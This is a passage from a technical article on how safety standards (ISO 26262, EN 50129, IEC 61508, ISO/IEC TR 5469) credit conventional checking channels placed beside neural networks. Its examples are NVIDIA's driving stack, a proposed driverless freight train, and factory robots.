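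Outside assessors have examined parts of the system. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the operating system DriveOS 6.0 conforms to ASIL D, and that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. Another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA also had the best overall score of the 49 models that the crash-testing organisation Euro NCAP examined in 2025. That score includes crash protection as well as emergency braking and lane keeping, so it doesn't measure how often one stack catches the other's errors.

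NVIDIA itself calls the conventional stack "safety-certified", but its product page names neither the standard nor the level. Huang made the broader claim that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was safety certified. The certificates and assessments that NVIDIA lists cover less than he claimed. An operating system's ASIL D rating doesn't show that a program running on it detects pedestrians.

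NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs the company's driving model with "independent safety checks", again without a published analysis of what the two share. RoboHorizon reports that both stacks in the CLA run on a single Orin chip. Sharing a chip is compatible with ISO 26262 if the developer can show that no single fault in the chip defeats both stacks, but it makes the common-cause analysis more important.

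The main gap is that NVIDIA has published no rate of missed detections or false alarms for the safety stack. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, explains how a maker could produce such evidence. Its illustrative targets include at most one needless emergency stop at high speed per 10,000 hours, and at most one serious conflict at an unprotected junction, of a kind the people involved could not generally have controlled, per 20,000 hours. Supporting the junction target with 95 per cent confidence takes about 60,000 hours of driving without such a conflict. Those hours must also resemble customers' driving, because motorway hours provide little evidence about city junctions.

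Topan and colleagues set a target of one fatal failure in 10 to 100 million hours, far more than a test fleet can drive, so they also use simulation. They check how far the simulator can be trusted by replaying a recorded drive with the same software and inputs and looking for differences from what happened on the road. These methods are sound, but the targets are examples, not results for the CLA. TÜV Rheinland has also assessed the safety planning for a separate, Level 4 system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The finished product still needs its own evidence, which depends on good planning.

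The driver did not have to intervene during La Rocco's test ride in central Berlin, despite cargo bikes, manoeuvring lorries and roadworks. On one right turn, the car moved briskly enough that a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. A ride like this can reveal a weakness, but it is much too short to estimate a failure rate. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz plan to update the software over the air. Given what Terrosi and colleagues found about retraining, the companies would need to measure the two stacks together after each update.

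### A freight train without a driver

Railways have long used one system to supervise another. Automatic train operation accelerates and brakes the train, while automatic train protection enforces speed limits and keeps the train from passing the end of its permitted route. Protection needs the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, but operation can have a lower one, because protection will stop the train if operation makes an error. A network that drove the train to save energy could therefore safely be used for operation.

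A train with nobody aboard must also detect obstacles, which no existing protection system does. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) examines whether a driverless freight train on ordinary open track could be certified. In its design, a conventional program called the *kernel* makes every braking decision by fixed rules, without AI. It slows the train with the service brakes if an obstacle is far away, stops the train if the obstacle stays there, and applies the emergency brakes if the obstacle is too close. Existing signalling keeps other trains off the track, so the detector only has to find obstacles such as people, fallen trees and cars.

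The conventional parts follow the European standards EN 50128 (2011) for software and EN 50129 (2018) for safety-related electronic systems. EN 50716, published in 2023, is the successor to EN 50128. Neither EN 50128 nor EN 50129 covers how to verify a trained network, so Peleska and colleagues use UL 4600 and ISO 21448 for the obstacle detector. Their wider design could also use networks to read signals and refine the train's position, but the risk figures cover only obstacle detection.

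#### Six channels in three modules

Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. If the channels disagree, the module also raises a failure flag. If they give different distances, the module passes on the shorter one. A module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or the voting program fails.

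Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle 0.16 per cent of the time. The researchers also assume two events a day in which there is an obstacle or the images are too poor to use. With m independent modules that must all agree the track is clear, the rate of missed obstacles is

$$\text{HR} = \lambda\,(p_n\,p_c)^m$$

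where λ is 2/24 events per hour, and p_n and p_c are the error probabilities of the network and the conventional channel. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. Peleska and colleagues consider this level sufficient because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. Trains with dangerous goods would keep a driver.

| Modules that must agree | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the tolerable rate |
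|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 1,300 times too high |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | About twice too high |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 290 times lower |

This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove an extremely low error rate for any network. A few thousand test images are enough to measure an error rate of 4 per cent, and multiplying the individual error rates gives the combined rate.

Requiring all three modules to agree makes needless stops more likely, because a false report from any of the six channels stops the train. If each channel raised a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, the train would make an emergency stop about once a week in continuous running. Peleska and colleagues suggest requiring only two modules to agree once the channels improve. By their formula, each channel could then miss at most about 2.5 per cent of obstacles.

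#### The statistical argument

The first part of the argument estimates how often the network misses an obstacle. The researchers analyse the trained network mathematically to divide the possible images into classes, each containing images that have the same types of obstacle and that the network treats alike, whether correctly or incorrectly. They then test the network on independently drawn images until every known class has appeared. They use the number of images drawn to estimate the probability that an undiscovered class exists. They assume that the network would miss every obstacle in such a class, so they add the estimated probability to the measured error rate. For the conventional channel, a class consists of the images that take the same path through the program.

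The next step is to show that the two channels fail independently. An existing algorithm identifies which pixels led each channel to its answer. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels, and the other by its radiator grille. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related across many images. If they are, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. Otherwise, Peleska and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and that their probabilities can be multiplied.

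That conclusion is too strong, because twilight can hide the wheels and the grille at the same time, so channels that rely on different parts of a car can still miss the same car. Separately written programs failed together for the same reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. The researchers do handle one shared cause, weather that ruins the images, by having the cameras detect fog or snow and report a failure, but an obstacle that is merely hard to see would not trigger that report.

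A small amount of dependence between the channels would overturn the result. If 1 obstacle in 10,000 is so hard to see that all six channels miss it, the hazard rate is at least 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 80 times the tolerable rate. To stay within the limit, the channels may jointly miss at most about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, by the 3/n rule. If each train met two obstacles a day, a fleet of 1,000 would need more than three years. Adding radar or LiDAR, which Peleska and colleagues recommend as a further step, would probably help more than a fourth pair of cameras.

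Peleska and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a way to achieve fail-safe behaviour only against random hardware faults. The standard therefore gives the six channels no credit for their main purpose, which is to catch learned-function errors. The case for that credit has to come from UL 4600 and ISO 21448, and neither provides a tolerable rate for a railway.

Peleska and colleagues conclude that slow freight and metro trains can be certified under today's standards but high-speed passenger trains cannot, because the researchers found evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. Their work supports a more modest conclusion about how to confine the network to one component and what error rates that component would need. The 4 per cent figure is an assumption that railway experts found plausible. The researchers tested their network analysis on handwritten digits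 because no public collection of images of railway obstacles existed.

### The diverse monitor in industry

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the road and railway standards adapt many of its ideas. Its second edition (2010) lists the *diverse monitor* as a technique for tolerating software faults. The monitor follows a different specification from the main program and has to ensure only that the main program's actions are safe, not that they are correct. If the main program heads towards a dangerous state, the monitor brings the equipment to a safe one. For SIL 4, the standard highly recommends running the monitor on a separate computer, but makes no such recommendation for a monitor that shares the main computer.

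A factory can go further and leave the network out of the safety function. Suppose a network plans the movements of a robot arm, and a conventional safety controller stops the arm when a laser scanner detects a person nearby. IEC 61508 allows the arm's ordinary control system to remain outside the safety requirements if it is independent of the safety controller and the factory identifies its dangerous failures. The factory may then claim a dangerous failure rate for the control system no lower than one in 100,000 hours, and must support this claim with data.

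Suppose the tolerable rate of dangerous events is one in 10 million hours. If the network causes a dangerous movement once in 100,000 hours, the safety controller may fail on at most 1 in 100 of those movements, which corresponds to SIL 2. But the factory would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous movement to support the rate assumed for the network. If it has no such data and the arm might move dangerously every day, the factory can no longer count failures per demand under the standard. The safety controller may then fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, which requires SIL 3. A network without evidence is therefore acceptable, but it makes the safety controller more expensive.

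#### Classes of AI use

IEC 61508 barely covers neural networks. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, first published in January 2024, fills some of the gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national version the same year. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A checking channel falls into the third category.

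TR 5469 sorts each application by *usage level*:

- **A:** The AI is part of the safety function. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, and at A2 it cannot.
- **B:** Developers use the AI only to create the safety function, with the same distinction between B1 and B2.
- **C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect safety indirectly, for example by making the safety controller intervene more often.
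- **D:** The AI is outside the safety function, and separation and limits on its behaviour prevent it from affecting safety.

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but other methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. A small network that an engineer can check on every possible input might be Class I, while a large perception network is Class II at best.

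The same network can move between usage levels without changing its weights. The network would be at A1 if the robot arm relied on it to detect people. With the laser scanner and safety controller in place, it is at C, or at D if it cannot add to the demands on the controller. This change of level is the main credit the report gives for a checking channel. The report is guidance, so a developer cannot claim to comply with it as with a standard.

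Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, shows that the guidance will again cover conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and BSI describes the scope as unchanged from the original. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. Its project record shows that voting and comments on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC does not appear to have published any of the three parts since then.

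### How the standards compare

The table compares the standards from the point of view of a developer who wants to put a checking channel beside a neural network.

| Standard | Credit for the checking channel | Evidence required | Left to the assessor's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | The network can drop to QM if the checking channel meets the whole requirement at ASIL D | ASIL D development, analysis of shared causes, hardware failure rates | Whether the two parts are independent enough |
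| ISO 21448 (2022) | The reduction in risk that the developer can demonstrate | Triggering conditions, tests of known scenarios, a search for unknown ones | Whether the search went far enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Support for the safety argument, with no fixed reduction | Evidence about data, design, tests and operation | How far a monitor makes up for weak evidence about the network |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Support for claims in the safety case, with no fixed reduction | A safety case, independent assessment, measurements in service | Whether the evidence justifies the claims |
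| EN 50128 (2011) and EN 50129 (2018) | Redundancy counts towards fail-safe behaviour only for random hardware faults | Development to the required SIL, hazard rates | How to treat errors of a trained network |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | The network can stay outside the safety function | A safety controller at the required SIL, independence, data for any claimed failure rate of the network | Whether the controller covers every dangerous action |
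| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | The network can move from usage level A to C or D | None, because the report is guidance | Which class and usage level apply |
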